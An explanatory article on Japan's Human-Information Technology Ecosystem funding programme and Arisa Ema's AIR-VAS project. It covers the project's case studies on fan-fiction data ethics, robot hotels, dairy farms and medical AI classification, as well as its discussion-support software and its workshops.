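# Japan's Human-Information Technology Ecosystem programme and its funding of Arisa Ema's work on AI and society

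## The funding programme and the grant to Ema's group

The Human-Information Technology Ecosystem (HITE) was a Japanese public funding programme for research on information technology and society. It ran from April 2016 to March 2024 under the Research Institute of Science and Technology for Society (RISTEX). RISTEX belongs to the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a large public research funder, and funds research on social problems and on technology's place in society. HITE supported 24 research projects, on topics as varied as legal responsibility for accidents involving AI, the future of housework and the ethics of molecule-sized robots. JST's *About HITE R&D Focus Area* describes the programme's purpose as "a harmonious relationship between information technology and humanity".

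One of the first five grants went to an interdisciplinary group led by Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo. The project, called Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility – Values Awareness Support (AIR-VAS), ran from November 2016 to March 2020, ending four years before the programme did. Ema's field is science and technology studies, which examines how science and technology shape society and are shaped by it. Ema earned a doctorate at the University of Tokyo and held a post at Kyoto University before joining Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, according to the World Economic Forum's *Arisa Ema*.

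### AIR before the grant

Ema's group existed before the grant. In 2014 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence put a drawing of a female android on the cover of its journal, and critics on social media attacked it as an outdated image of women. Ema discussed the controversy in a January 2017 interview for JST's *Human-Information Technology Ecosystem Vol.01*, a booklet about the programme. Ema had realised from it that researchers who build information technology and researchers who study its social effects had nowhere to meet, and so founded a study group with some colleagues, Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility (AIR).

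AIR's members came from very different academic cultures and spent a year building trust. Ema thought their discussions would almost certainly have failed without it. The group had no leader, and anyone with an interesting idea could form a new team around it. By the time of the interview, members had visited a robot hotel and farms that used information technology, and had begun an oral history of the 1980s AI boom. AIR had also drawn up survey questions about AI and society in the 2015 fiscal year. RISTEX used them as a model for its own survey in 2016, the same year it chose to fund AIR-VAS. The group existed before the grant, and some of the work the grant paid for was already under way.

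### Why RISTEX created HITE

RISTEX began planning the programme in January 2015, when Japanese newspapers and professional journals were full of talk about machines overtaking people. Its staff interviewed 72 experts that year. Kokuryo's (2020) slides, *人と情報技術の『なじんだ』社会の実現のための人文・社会科学*, list 27 scholars in the humanities and social sciences, 19 information scientists and 22 people from companies and elsewhere, which adds up to only 68. The interviewers asked people to mark their expectations by hand on a chart with one axis running from small change to large and the other from pessimism to optimism. The published chart shows 33 responses, spread widely across both axes.

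Jiro Kokuryo, a professor of policy management at Keio University, supervised HITE from start to finish. According to the programme's closing activity report, *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 事後評価用資料* (Kokuryo, 2023), the planners found from the interviews that people described the new technologies through so many different images and metaphors that neither the benefits nor the risks were clear. They concluded that assessment by experts alone would not settle the matter, and that people with a stake in a technology should help to decide, early in its development, what might count as a problem.

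Doing that takes people, places to meet and methods, and the planners judged that Japan didn't have enough of any of them. Very few researchers worked on such questions, no standing arrangement brought them together with engineers, and the grants available since the 1990s had been too small and irregular to train successors. The funder was making the case for its own programme, but at least one researcher's experience supports it. Akihiko Konagaya, who builds robots out of biological molecules, told JST's interviewer about attending an American research meeting where ethicists were part of the project. Back in Japan, Konagaya's team looked for ethicists to work with but struggled to find common ground with any.

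Several ministries had set up panels on AI and society by then. Kokuryo argued that panels could list issues, but that someone had to do the sustained underlying research. The American Future of Life Institute offered an example of funding such work, having used a donation of 10 million dollars from Elon Musk to support 37 projects on AI and its benefits to society.

In JST's *戦略的創造研究推進事業（社会技術研究開発）提案募集のご案内* (2016), the first call for proposals, Kokuryo used privacy as an example of why it is worth starting early. The first internet users gave privacy little thought, and it later became a very hard problem. Kokuryo also saw a danger in groundless fear. If the public rejects a technology on instinct, its developers come to see public reaction as a nuisance and stop asking for it, then spend a great deal of money before someone halts the work on ethical grounds.

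HITE was an awkward fit for RISTEX, which mostly funded attempts to solve problems that people already had. People in a town with an ageing population know who the stakeholders are, but those who will be affected by a technology still in the laboratory may not know that they have a stake in it.

### Najimi and the co-evolution platform

In April 2016 the education ministry set HITE's overall goal as a society in which information technology and people have *najimi*, an everyday Japanese word that suggests familiarity, or the way a thing settles in with use. JST traced its use of the word to a 1998 textbook on information systems by Shoji Ura and colleagues, who argued that a computer system must fit the activities of the organisation around it.

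RISTEX deliberately left the word najimi undefined. Applicants had to define it themselves, and then define it again when their projects finished. Kokuryo reasoned that values and institutions change along with technology, so fixing an ideal society in advance would also determine which problems anyone could find. Under Ema's definition, which was about fairness, najimi exists when developers have taken people's differing values into account and the people who hold those values can all benefit from a technology, or at least are not made worse off by it.

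Ema also had a reservation about the idea. In the 2017 interview, Ema said of society and its technologies that "if we fit in too well with them, it will become invisible". The objection is fair, because the programme's apparent goal is comfort and people stop examining what they no longer notice. The later definition partly addresses it.

That definition came in December 2023, three months before the programme closed. In the closing report, Kokuryo describes najimi as a state in which technical development and the improvement of society and wellbeing advance together naturally. People in that state can resolve contradictions between a technology and the society they want, or at least have the means to do so. Around a third of the projects that had finished by then had described najimi in a similar way, as a shifting balance that has to be maintained.

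At one meeting, participants remarked that this sounded close to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems conform to human goals, preferences or ethical principles. Kokuryo's report describes alignment as a technical design task deeply connected to najimi, but doesn't take the comparison further. The two are only partly alike, because alignment, so defined, adjusts the machine to people, while HITE expected people, laws and habits to change as well.

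The programme aimed to create a "co-evolution platform". In the 2016 call, "platform" meant the tools and arrangements that help different kinds of people communicate and work together. Kokuryo associated it with protocol, meaning shared words and agreed manners for a discussion between, say, an engineer and a consumer. He also associated it with emergence, meaning the unplanned results when such people interact. The platform was meant for spotting problems early, having many parties weigh them, and passing recommendations to engineers and lawmakers.

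The platform's form remained undecided for years. Some projects tried to build software for it and gave up. In 2023 HITE identified itself, with its network of people, concepts and methods, as the platform, or a prototype of one. By that definition, the programme could hardly fail to deliver a platform. The 2016 call had set a harder test by requiring the platform to continue after the programme ended, and Kokuryo conceded in the closing report that the platform could not yet support itself.

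### From the call to the grant

HITE held four yearly calls. The figures for the first three come from JST's *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 中間評価用資料*, a collection of data for the mid-term evaluation. The figures for the fourth come from Kokuryo's closing report.

| Call | Full proposals | Interviewed | Funded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 54 | 10 | 5 | 9.3% |
| 2017 | 55 | 19 | 6 | 10.9% |
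| 2018 | 50 | 17 | 7 | 14.0% |
| 2019 (with the UK) | 31 | 29 | 6 | 19.4% |

AIR-VAS was selected in the 2016 call, which had the lowest success rate. That rate probably makes the competition look stiffer than it was, because many applicants had misread the brief. They proposed to solve social problems with information technology, when RISTEX wanted people to find the problems that information technology might cause. RISTEX narrowed the wording the next year.

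The call for the first round opened on 14 June 2016 and closed on 5 August. Kokuryo and the programme's advisers sorted the written proposals in September and interviewed the ten finalists on 3 and 6 October. Besides considering quality, they gave priority to proposals that would help build the platform. The advisers included an AI researcher, a philosopher, an economist and a director of a consumer association. RISTEX also awarded six small planning grants, four of them to teams that had applied for full funding. Three of the six teams won full funding in 2017.

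Later in October, Kokuryo met each team that RISTEX planned to fund and explained what the programme expected. Papers and conference talks would not be enough. Each project should also put issues on the public agenda, make policy proposals, share its findings with the people developing the technology, and turn what it learned into general methods that others could use. It should stay in close touch with the managers and with other projects. Each team then wrote a research plan, which the managers commented on and revisited every year.

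Each of the 18 projects from the first three calls also had two or three advisers who knew its subject or could help with management. Some researchers said that having an adviser attend their events kept them alert. Once a year, until the pandemic, everyone went on a two-day retreat. The first, in January 2017, drew 62 people, and Ema's team discussed a paper it was preparing. A year later the team reported on its progress to Kokuryo and the advisers. The advisers and retreats brought closer supervision than a research grant usually does, and gave Ema's group regular contact with lawyers, doctors and engineers in the other projects.

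RISTEX had planned for HITE to last six years, and a partnership with Britain added two more. In September 2018, JST held a workshop with the Economic and Social Research Council, a British public funder, for seven researchers from the UK and ten from Japan. The two funders and Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council then opened the 2019 call for joint projects, and a board of assessors from both countries made the final choice in London. The six winning projects started in January 2020. AIR-VAS finished that March, so it overlapped with the British phase for only three months.

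### What AIR-VAS received and promised

AIR-VAS received 34.636 million yen in direct costs, which exclude the host university's overheads. That was about 4.4% of the 787.498 million yen that HITE spent on research. About 26 million yen of that total went to ten planning studies. The 24 full projects received an average of 31.7 million yen, slightly less than Ema's group. AIR-VAS ranked third among the first five projects, which received between 15.9 and 45.6 million yen each.

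The grant averaged roughly 10 million yen a year over 41 months, half the guideline ceiling of 20 million. The final member list had 18 people, which works out to about 560,000 yen a year each. That could cover travel, events, software and some assistance, but hardly salaries across the team. Most members already had university or institute posts.

The group set out to tackle silos, known in Japanese as *takotsubo*, after the pots used to trap octopuses. People with different values keep to their own groups, and when they do meet, they often end up in an online row like the one over the journal cover. The first aim in Ema's first-year report, *多様な価値への気づきを支援するシステムとその研究体制の構築*, was a software prototype to help researchers notice values unlike their own. The second was a way to develop, run and maintain such systems.

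The aims had broadened by the time of Ema's final report, which has the same Japanese title. They were now to make diverse values visible and to build a research community that draws in other communities. Software had become just one means to the first aim, alongside case studies, interviews and oral history.

The final report also lists numerical targets. To make values visible, the group was to produce at least five case analyses or summaries of issues, study at least ten people or organisations, and find at least two partner projects for displaying differences of opinion. For the research community, the group promised at least ten workshops, at least two training or publicity efforts, and at least five talks or publications that invited criticism of its methods.

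These targets are modest for 18 people over more than three years, and they measure activity. A group could reach them all without anyone becoming aware of a value they had previously missed. Ema listed such awareness separately, as an outcome to measure quantitatively, along with a lasting network that would meet regularly.

AIR's members came from 15 institutions. Ema describes the group as a mix of ethicists and philosophers, information scientists, and specialists in science and technology studies or science communication who connect the other two groups. Their departments included informatics, letters, sociology and medicine, and one member worked at a stem cell institute. At first AIR was a single flat group in which everybody was supposed to contribute to everything. Later it had a management group of five: Ema, Hiromitsu Hattori, Naonori Akiya, Hirotaka Osawa and Nobutsugu Kanzaki.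 Hattori, an information scientist at Ritsumeikan University, led the work on the prototype.

### Related HITE projects

Osawa, of the University of Tsukuba, is the only other AIR-VAS member among the lead researchers of the 24 projects. Osawa led a study of how science fiction has influenced AI from October 2018 to March 2022, with a budget of 28.448 million yen. The study brought writers and editors together with researchers to imagine how AI might enter society. Its first year and a half overlapped with AIR-VAS.

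Hiroshi Nakagawa's project, PATH-AI, was part of the British phase. It compared Japanese and British attitudes to privacy, agency and trust in AI. Nakagawa led it with David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute in London. It received 24 million yen and ran from January 2020 to March 2023. Nakagawa worked at the AI centre of RIKEN, a national research institute where Ema had been a visiting researcher since 2017. Nakagawa and Ema later wrote a policy paper on the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

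It is uncertain whether Ema took part in either project. HITE's lists of funded projects name only the lead researchers. A table of outside activities in Kokuryo's closing report lists only Ema's own project beside Ema's name. That does not rule out membership of another project, because the table also lists only Osawa's own project for Osawa, who certainly belonged to AIR-VAS. Ema's joint authorship with Nakagawa shows that the two worked together on policy, but not that Ema was a member of PATH-AI.

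## Case studies, field interviews and oral histories

### The fan-fiction dispute

AIR-VAS's fullest study of a clash of values concerned a paper by other researchers, Omi, Nishihara and Yamanishi of Ritsumeikan University. *Study of Harmful Expressions Filtering* (2017), written for the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, described the first stage of work on software to keep sexual writing away from minors. Filters of the time could catch explicit words but often missed metaphors and partly masked words, because their meaning depends on the site and the surrounding text.

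The team collected examples from the top ten adults-only stories in a weekly ranking from October 2016 on pixiv, a Japanese site where people share drawings and fiction. The stories were fan fiction, which amateurs write about characters from existing comics, books or films. Eight of the ten were about love between men, a genre with mostly female writers and readers. Omi sorted the stories' 7,009 sentences by hand and found that 3,199 were sexual in some way. About two thirds of those contained no sexual wording and were sexual only in context. The team concluded that a filter would have to recognise context as well as words.

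The team drew heavy criticism online for the way it presented its data. It printed a table of the stories' web addresses and the writers' pen names, quoted sentences from the stories, and treated them as examples of obscene writing that could harm the young.

In informatics, a table like that is good practice because it credits the source and lets other people check the data. The researchers also had a purpose that few would oppose, and the stories were on a public website. But the fan writers felt exposed by the table. They had posted their stories for other fans, in a section closed to minors, and had not agreed to have them used as data. Fan fiction usually borrows its characters without a licence, so its writers have good reason to avoid attention and little legal basis for complaint. Ema, Komatani and colleagues (2019), in *Clarifying Privacy, Property, and Power*, described them as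 "a vulnerable community with a weak legal position".

Fan studies scholars had dealt with this problem years earlier. In *The Ethics of Studying Online Fandom*, Busse (2018) recalled founding a journal in 2007 with an attribution policy that put fan communities' standards ahead of academic custom. Busse's own rule, which an engineer looking for text to analyse would probably never have come across, was that the fan's interests come first when they conflict with the academic's.

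The companion paper *It's Public, and also Private* (Osawa, Ema and colleagues, 2018) describes how engineers and humanities researchers, including specialists in law and ethics, worked through the affair together. They discussed what had gone wrong and identified the issues in their own fields. They debated whether the purpose of the research was acceptable, how to build ethical values into such a system, and what lessons the case held for AI governance. Ema's 2017 report to JST adds the question of who owns the data. The main issue is whether posting a story on an open website amounts to consenting to any use of it. Ema's group thought it did not, because users may not realise that such uses are possible.

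The debate took place among researchers, so it probably includes the fan writers' views only second-hand. The group also had a tie to the engineers, since Hattori, who led its software work, belonged to the same Ritsumeikan college as two of the criticised authors. That may have helped the group understand the engineers, but it made the fan writers' absence a bigger problem.

The group also wanted to change the instructions that conferences give to authors. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's undated *Matters to be attended when writing papers submitted to annual conferences* asks authors to respect other people's privacy, quote only when necessary, and state their sources clearly. It is unknown whether Ema's group influenced this guidance. The guidance doesn't obviously settle the dispute, because stating sources clearly is what exposed the fan writers.

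### The robot hotel, the dairy farms and the Diet Library report

Ema thought that studying only public conflicts would miss the ingenious ways people adapt technology to their own work. AIR had been visiting workplaces since 2015, and the grant paid for more visits. Members asked how people used and interacted with a technology, and how it changed their jobs.

One early subject was the Henn-na Hotel in Sasebo, Nagasaki prefecture, which the travel company HIS opened in July 2015 as the world's first hotel staffed by robots. Robots worked at reception and handled luggage, each room had a robotic concierge, and guests entered their rooms by face recognition, according to The People Space's *I need neither a holiday nor do I complain*. Osawa was lead author of two short papers about the hotel. The first, for a conference on human-robot interaction in Vienna in March 2017, was about the real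 risks and benefits of working with robots. The second, for a Lisbon conference that August, was about how work is reorganised once robots do part of it.

That was a better question than the common one of how many jobs robots would destroy, because a job consists of several tasks and a robot may take over only some of them. But the hotel was an unusual place to ask it and a poor guide to other employers, because its robots were part of the attraction. Only some of the credit belongs to the grant, since members had visited the hotel by the project's third month.

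The farm study came later and belongs more clearly to the grant. In July 2017, members went to Hokkaido, Japan's main dairy region, to interview people about AI in farming. Eight of them discussed the work at a meeting of applied philosophers the following April. In November 2018 the group published an article on dairy farms in *Joho Shori*, a Japanese computing magazine, without peer review. It covered trial and error with information technology and the resulting changes to employment, management and the farming community. Visiting farms is a good way to notice changes in the community, which studies of automation can easily overlook. But the group planned only one or two field studies a year, too few to show whether other farms had changed in the same way.

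Ema acknowledged in the final report to JST that other fieldwork never became a full paper. In 2016 the group interviewed people about self-driving cars and the teaching of programming, and in March 2019 it visited a welfare facility that used care robots. Some of this material appeared in a report for the National Diet Library, which commissions research for Japan's parliament.

The library commissioned the report, on AI, robots and employment, in the 2017 fiscal year, and AIR's members did most of the case studies. Ema described it as close to technology assessment, the practice of examining a technology's likely social effects before governments decide what to do about it. The report was also meant to bring out the different values people attach to work. The group briefed members of the Diet on the findings, but Ema didn't report when, or what the legislators did with them.

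In July 2018 the group put an updated English version, *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence/Robotics and Work/Employment*, on its website. Ema had noticed that Japanese organisations published plenty about AI and society but translated very little of it. The translators added background that Japanese readers would not have needed. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada cited the English version in a 2019 report on AI in East Asia.

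The final report may slightly overstate how many of the group's interviews fed into the Diet Library study. It lists security and cybersecurity among the interview topics, but the group's first recorded workshops on those subjects were in December 2018, five months after the study's English version came out.

### Medical AI

In January 2019 the group began a seminar series on medicine and AI with Keio University's medical AI centre and M3, a company that runs a website for doctors. Five seminars, held in just over five weeks, covered general practice, gastroenterology, internal medicine, genomic medicine and ophthalmology. A symposium on trust and clinical use followed in June, with speakers from the health ministry and the Japan Medical Association.

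Ema worked on the seminars with Katsue Nagakura, an editor at M3, and Takanori Fujita, a health policy researcher at Keio, and they also used them to collect evidence. *Trust in Medical AI* (Ema, Nagakura and Fujita, 2019) describes how they drew a diagram of a doctor's workflow and asked medical experts at the seminars where AI would run into difficulty. The experts raised concerns about accuracy, as well as dilemmas that better accuracy would not resolve.

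Ema, Nagakura and Fujita then created a classification and presented it in New York in February 2020, at a conference on AI, ethics and society. They published a policy recommendation based on it the same month. The English summary, *Proposal for Type Classification for Building Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2020), calls the categories "MA types". The full version, *医療 AI ソフトウェアシステムの開発と実装を推進するためのタイプ分類の提案* (2020), is in Japanese.

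The classification is based on the course of a patient's visit, which has four main steps: consultation, tests, diagnosis and treatment. Between them come three smaller steps, in which the doctor decides which tests to order, forms a hypothesis about the illness, and plans the treatment. In types A to C, AI supports the doctor in these smaller steps. Types D to F are classed as automation of the main steps. The classification excludes surgical robots and paperwork that plays no part in a diagnosis.

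Earlier schemes had ranked medical AI by its technical autonomy, sometimes by analogy with the levels used for self-driving cars. The researchers thought such rankings meant little to doctors, patients or officials. They described each type of medical AI by its technical requirements, including the user interface, and by its likely effects on medical staff and patients.

| Type | What the AI does | What the doctor does | Expected effect |
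|---|---|---|---|
| A: input support | Helps to collect or enter patient information | Interprets the information | Less data entry, though patients may need computer skills |
| B: secondary support | Offers a second opinion | Judges independently of the AI | Fewer missed findings, but no direct cut in workload |
| C: primary support | Analyses the case first, as accurately as an experienced doctor | Acts on the analysis | Less time spent interpreting results |
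| D: advanced support | Analyses the case and guides a doctor who lacks experience in the field | Acts on the analysis | Specialist care in places without specialists |
| E: automation with staff present | Gives a diagnosis or prescription to the patient and to staff at, for example, a pharmacy | Nothing | More places to get care |
| F: automation without staff | Gives a diagnosis or prescription directly to the patient, for example through a phone app | Nothing | Care at any time and place |

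The paper's best example is endoscopy of the digestive tract. If a doctor examines the images and then uses AI as a double check, the system is type B. If the AI points out a possible cancer during the examination, it is type C. The software may be equally accurate in both cases, but its purpose and interface differ, since a type B system has to let the doctor reach a judgement without being influenced by the AI. A hospital that bought "AI for endoscopy" without deciding which type it needed could easily get the wrong product.

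The line between types C and D is less convincing, because it depends on the doctor's experience and not on what the machine does. It also had legal consequences. *Questionnaire Survey Investigating Trust in Medical AI* (2020), by Ema, Nagakura and Fujita, notes that the health ministry announced in December 2018 that AI was only a support tool and that doctors were responsible for decisions. Ema and her colleagues took this to mean that Japan did not allow types D, E or F. That is plainly right for E and F, which involve no doctor. But in type D a doctor still acts on the analysis, and it isn't obvious why inexperience in one field should turn support into automation. In its press release, M3 (2020) drew the line differently, grouping D with E as systems that need a health professional only at the output stage.

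The policy recommendation has three parts. First, doctors and developers should agree on a system's purpose, and therefore its type, before they design it. A tool for catching missed findings can be useful even if it is not very accurate. Second, developers of type A systems should structure medical data for reuse from the start, because doctors write records to treat patients and the records are often too unstructured for machine learning. Third, reforms should put patients at the centre of medicine, possibly including a right to hold their own medical data in digital form.

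Ema and colleagues chose the word "types" because medical professionals had objected to "levels", which suggest progress towards full automation. The researchers insisted that no type was a step towards another. But their classification still partly implies a progression, because they expected type B to be useful only during a transition and wrote that truly patient-centred medicine would need types D, E and F.

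The choice of people consulted may have influenced the classification. None of the 17 speakers listed for the first six sessions represented patients, although Ema's group says it also heard from users. M3 was itself developing AI diagnostic tools, and the classification's stated purpose was to help bring medical AI into use. People on the clinical side told the group that the types would help different parties understand each other, but the group did not test this.

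AIR-VAS was one of three grants that supported the work. The other two were a grant on medical AI led by Fujita and one on AI ethics and governance led by Ema.

### Oral histories of the 1980s AI boom

AIR's remaining line of research was a set of interviews, begun in 2015, with people who had lived through Japan's earlier AI boom in the 1980s. Much of that boom was based on expert systems, programs that applied rules written down by specialists. The group wanted a historical view of the relationship between people and information technology, and Ema observed that nearly everyone else was discussing AI's future.

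During the grant, group members interviewed Hideyuki Nakashima, Masahiko Mizutani and Yasuki Saito. The group published the interviews with Nakashima and Saito on its website. In 2019 members also interviewed veterans of AIUEO, an AI study group. During these interviews they obtained material from a 1984 AIUEO meeting and prepared a transcript for publication. This material may be the most valuable in the collection because it records what people said before they knew how the AI boom would end. Knowing the outcome colours what people remember in interviews thirty years later.

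The group produced few oral histories because it took such care over each one. Each interview lasted two or three hours. Members transcribed it in full, added a note on every person and technical term, checked the facts, and sent the text to the interviewee for approval. The transcripts are therefore a good source for historians, who may want details that an editor would have cut. But the group never used the interviews together to make an argument about what the first researchers valued or where they disagreed.

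### The evaluators' objection

A central criticism in JST's official evaluation, published in July 2020, was that Ema's reports did not explain which opposing values the oral histories and fieldwork had revealed, or how those values conflicted. The evaluators said this made the work difficult to assess as research, and they made the same criticism of the medical AI types. They also complained that Ema had not shown how the project related to earlier studies.

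The objection is fair for the oral histories, because someone still has to analyse an annotated transcript. It is a little harsh on the fieldwork, which Ema had intended to capture people's ingenuity as well as their disagreements. Still, the project had promised to make diverse values visible, and a study of how jobs change does that only if it also shows who welcomed the changes and who did not.

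The fan-fiction study is a clear exception. Ema and colleagues identified the two sides, what each stood to lose, and the assumption about public data that divided them. They published this in *Proceedings of the IEEE*, a well-known engineering journal, more than a year before the evaluation, but the evaluators did not mention it. Ema's final report may partly explain the omission, since it covers the study in a few lines and does not describe the conflict. Someone who read only that report could reasonably have concluded that the group had found very little.

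The medical work falls in between, because its classification lists effects on doctors and patients but doesn't present them as competing values. Yet there was a conflict between doctors who wanted to rule out full automation as a goal for the time being and patients who might gain from care without a doctor, especially where specialists are scarce. The authors addressed the doctors' objection in a short note about the choice of the word "types" and made the case for patients separately, in their third recommendation. Presenting the two together would have answered much of the evaluators' complaint.

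## Discussion software, workshops and teaching

AIR-VAS's case studies described clashes of values after they had happened. The group also built software to help people notice each other's values while they were talking.

### How the CSRW prototype worked

CSRW stands for Computer Supported Responsive Work, according to Ema's first-year report to JST. The name resembles computer-supported cooperative work, the study of how people use computers to work together. The developers call the software AIR-VAS, which is also the project's name. Hattori developed it with Mamoru Yoshizoe, who was an undergraduate at Ritsumeikan when the project began.

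They designed the prototype for events where several groups discuss a subject at the same time. People at one table usually learn what the others talked about only when someone reports back at the end, when it is too late to use it. The prototype was meant to pass material between tables during the discussion.

In the early version of the software, someone typed in what people said; later, a microphone and speech recognition handled most of the input. The software then counted how often each word came up and which words appeared together. *Values Awareness Support* (Yoshizoe, Hattori and colleagues, 2018) describes two displays of the results, one showing word frequencies and the other a network in which lines join words that occur together. If people at one table kept mentioning robots and loneliness together, for instance, the network would link the two words.

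The last step was the exchange between tables. Yoshizoe, Hattori and colleagues (2021) explain in *グループディスカッションにおける可視化情報提示に基づく気づき支援* that the software picked out part of one group's network as that group's characteristic opinion, then redrew another group's network to include it. The second group would see unfamiliar words attached to its own discussion, and the developers hoped its members would wonder why somebody had brought them up.

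The group's software displayed the vocabulary of a conversation, and participants had to work out the values for themselves. This was a weak point, because groups at two tables could both talk constantly about privacy and surveillance and hold opposite views of them. The group had originally wanted software that would detect and classify the values in a conversation, but Ema still listed this as an unsolved problem in her report for the 2017 fiscal year.

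### From Miraikan to outside events

The first large trial took place on 16 September 2017 at Miraikan, a national science museum in Tokyo, where about 70 people discussed what a society with AI should be like. The Japanese Society for Science and Technology Studies organised the event with RISTEX. It opened with short talks by AI and robotics researchers, scholars from the humanities and social sciences, a lawyer, a journalist and a player of Go, a board game at which AI had recently beaten the best humans. In *AI and Society*, Ema (2018) describes these talks as a way to begin the dialogue.

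The software handled an event of this size, but typing in the discussion was too slow. Ema told JST that this difficulty was already obvious and that the team would look into speech input. The delay was a serious problem because another table's idea is of little use once the conversation has moved on.

Hattori's team added speech input in the 2018 fiscal year and tried it in university classes and workshops with about 20 people. One trial was a December 2018 conference session on military uses of AI. Ema reported to JST that by the end of that fiscal year the team had a workable way of running the system in real discussions. In 2019 the team improved the displays and began trying the software at events run by people outside the project. The group had promised at least two partner projects, but Ema's final report names no outside user of the software.

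### Whether the software helped

Ema's final report to JST is fairly favourable. In questionnaires, people at the events said they valued seeing different arguments displayed. Users also said the automatic transcripts made discussions easier to analyse. But outsiders still needed project members to help with the speech recognition equipment and fix faults, and the group hadn't managed to do the quantitative evaluation it had planned.

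These benefits are real, but they are weak evidence for the main claim. Any decent transcription program would make analysis easier, and people can enjoy a display without learning from it. In their 2018 paper, Yoshizoe and colleagues assessed the software by comparing the discussion in a workshop with the displays. That was a sensible first step, but one workshop is hardly enough to show whether the claim is true.

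JST's evaluators concluded in July 2020 that the group had not demonstrated the prototype's effectiveness, which is hard to dispute. They were unsure that it could reveal diverse values, the aim stated in the project's title, and thought that the group had not made the prototype's distinctive features clear. This last criticism is a little harsh, because Ema had explained that earlier tools also displayed discussions, but that this one let simultaneous discussions draw on each other.

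A fair test would have compared tables discussing the same subject. The group could have assigned tables at random, showing some of them material from other tables and the rest only their own words. Before and after the discussion, each participant could have written down what people who disagreed with them cared about, and those people could have judged whether the description was accurate. This would have measured awareness of other people's values, which a count of new ideas or a satisfaction survey would not. A third set of tables, with a person passing arguments between them, would have shown whether the software was worth using.

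In *議論の活発さを反映した共起ネットワーク図の提示による効果の検討*, Muraoka, Ishikawa and colleagues (2020) showed students word networks from other groups in their class. They used student ratings and the teacher's assessment of the discussions to compare ordinary networks with ones adjusted to reflect how lively the discussion had been. The ordinary networks tended to do better, perhaps because students could choose for themselves which topics to take up.

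There is also some later evidence for the Ritsumeikan software. In *Information Sharing Method Between Groups Using Distributed Representation for Discussion Support System*, Yoshizoe and Hattori (2022) acknowledged that choosing material by word counts had produced poor prompts, and they switched to a language model that compares the meaning of what people say. In an experiment reported in *Introducing Stimulus Information Generation using Scene Segmentation* (Yoshizoe and Hattori, 2025), unusual ideas from other groups led people to produce more diverse ideas. This is encouraging, but the system had changed a lot by then, and people can produce more diverse ideas without better understanding each other's values.

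Development of the software has continued since the grant ended. In February 2026, Ritsumeikan University was looking for about 15 volunteers to hold three 20-minute discussions using AIR-VAS, with no typing required. The 2018 and 2020 reports to JST both give a public web address for the prototype, but it is unclear whether that version still runs.

Those volunteers were to talk with an AI agent on a monitor as well as with each other. In *議論支援システムAIR-VASへのLLMに基づく議論エージェントの導入とその効果*, Naka, Yoshizoe and Hattori (2024) had introduced an agent that uses a large language model to suggest viewpoints missing from the conversation. The agent lets a single group use the system. It also departs from the original idea, because participants hear what a model has generated instead of what people at another table think.

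Ema's group also warned in its annual reports that a tool for noticing values could be used for censorship or to pressure people to conform to somebody's morals. The risk would have grown if the software had become good at identifying what each group believed. The researchers' main precaution was to present their methods for criticism at an academic conference every year.

### Ethically Aligned Design and The Future Society

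In fiscal year 2017, the project shifted its emphasis from making values visible to building a research community. It did much of this work through meetings.

| Date | Subject | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 2017 | *Ethically Aligned Design*, version 1 (nine sessions) | 44 |
| February–March 2018 | *Ethically Aligned Design*, version 2 (six sessions) | About 40 |
| May 2018 | Relations between people and machines, with French and Russian speakers | 50 |
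| July 2018 | European privacy law and its effects on Japan | 30 |
| December 2018 | AI and cybersecurity | 20 |
| December 2018 | AI and national security | 20 |
| June 2019 | AI and national security, second meeting | 30 |
| September 2019 | Extending the human body, a French-Japanese debate | About 180 |
| December 2019 | Human-machine interaction and ethics in East Asia | 20 |
| December 2019 | China's AI principles | 30 |

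The two longest series were about *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of AI ethics recommendations from the IEEE, an international association of engineers. The IEEE was revising the document and wanted comments. The first series met at Nagoya University, Kyoto University and a shared learning space called KOMAD, and the second at a RIKEN AI centre and the University of Tokyo. Anyone could attend. For the second series, the group invited Japanese researchers and practitioners to speak about cases from their fields, and some people from other HITE projects came.

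The group sent the IEEE its findings in English on how designers build values into a system, a major theme of the document, and how values vary in Japan. Ema and Nagakura also published a Japanese paper on the points raised. Ema's reports to JST don't list the individual concerns or identify any passage that the IEEE changed in response. The workshops could have influenced version 2, which came out later in 2017, after the first series finished. But the IEEE was collecting comments from many countries, so a similar passage in a later version would not prove that the idea came from these workshops.

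Members also had direct contact with people who worked on the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*. In May 2017 Ema and Nagakura moderated an open discussion for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. The panel included Danit Gal of the IEEE, Hattori, several AI researchers and a science fiction writer. Ema then published an article on how the IEEE had organised the writing of the document, using the framework of responsible research and innovation, which asks researchers to consider the social effects of their work early and to involve the people affected. The group was trying to get engineers and philosophers to work together, so the IEEE's way of organising such work was probably as useful to it as the IEEE's recommendations.

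Ema's group worked on a smaller scale with The Future Society, a think tank concerned with AI governance, whose AI Initiative was a global partner for the Miraikan event. When The Future Society submitted a report on an international public debate about AI to the European Parliament in September 2018, Ema's group prepared a Japanese translation, which the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence put on its website. The translation gave Japanese readers access to a foreign debate, but it is not evidence that Japanese views reached the Parliament.

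### Security and East Asia

The two security meetings in December 2018 were closed workshops that brought specialists in cybersecurity and defence technology together with AI researchers, philosophers and ethicists. Meeting in private probably helped participants speak frankly about a sensitive subject, but it also excluded the public, whose values the project wanted researchers to notice. The session on military AI that used the software took place at an academic conference the day after the first workshop. The group also commissioned articles on security for a special issue of *Joho Shori*, planned for June 2020.

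The East Asian meetings took place in the project's last months. About 20 invited people discussed ethics and human-machine interaction on 8 December 2019, and the next day Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, lectured on China's AI principles. Until then the group's foreign contacts had been mostly European and American. Ema planned to do more in Asia through a research group on AI governance that Singapore Management University was starting.

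The table omits one of the more unusual events. In May 2018, novelists and playwrights interviewed computer scientists and wrote fiction based on what they heard. This was a clever way to get researchers to see their work from another perspective, but Ema's reports don't describe the stories or how the researchers reacted to them.

### The University of Tokyo course

Ema began teaching a graduate course on AI and society at the University of Tokyo in April 2017, and it ran again in each of the next two years. It was open to students of computing, public policy, the humanities and the social sciences. About half the time went to lectures and half to group work. Some students later joined the project as research assistants.

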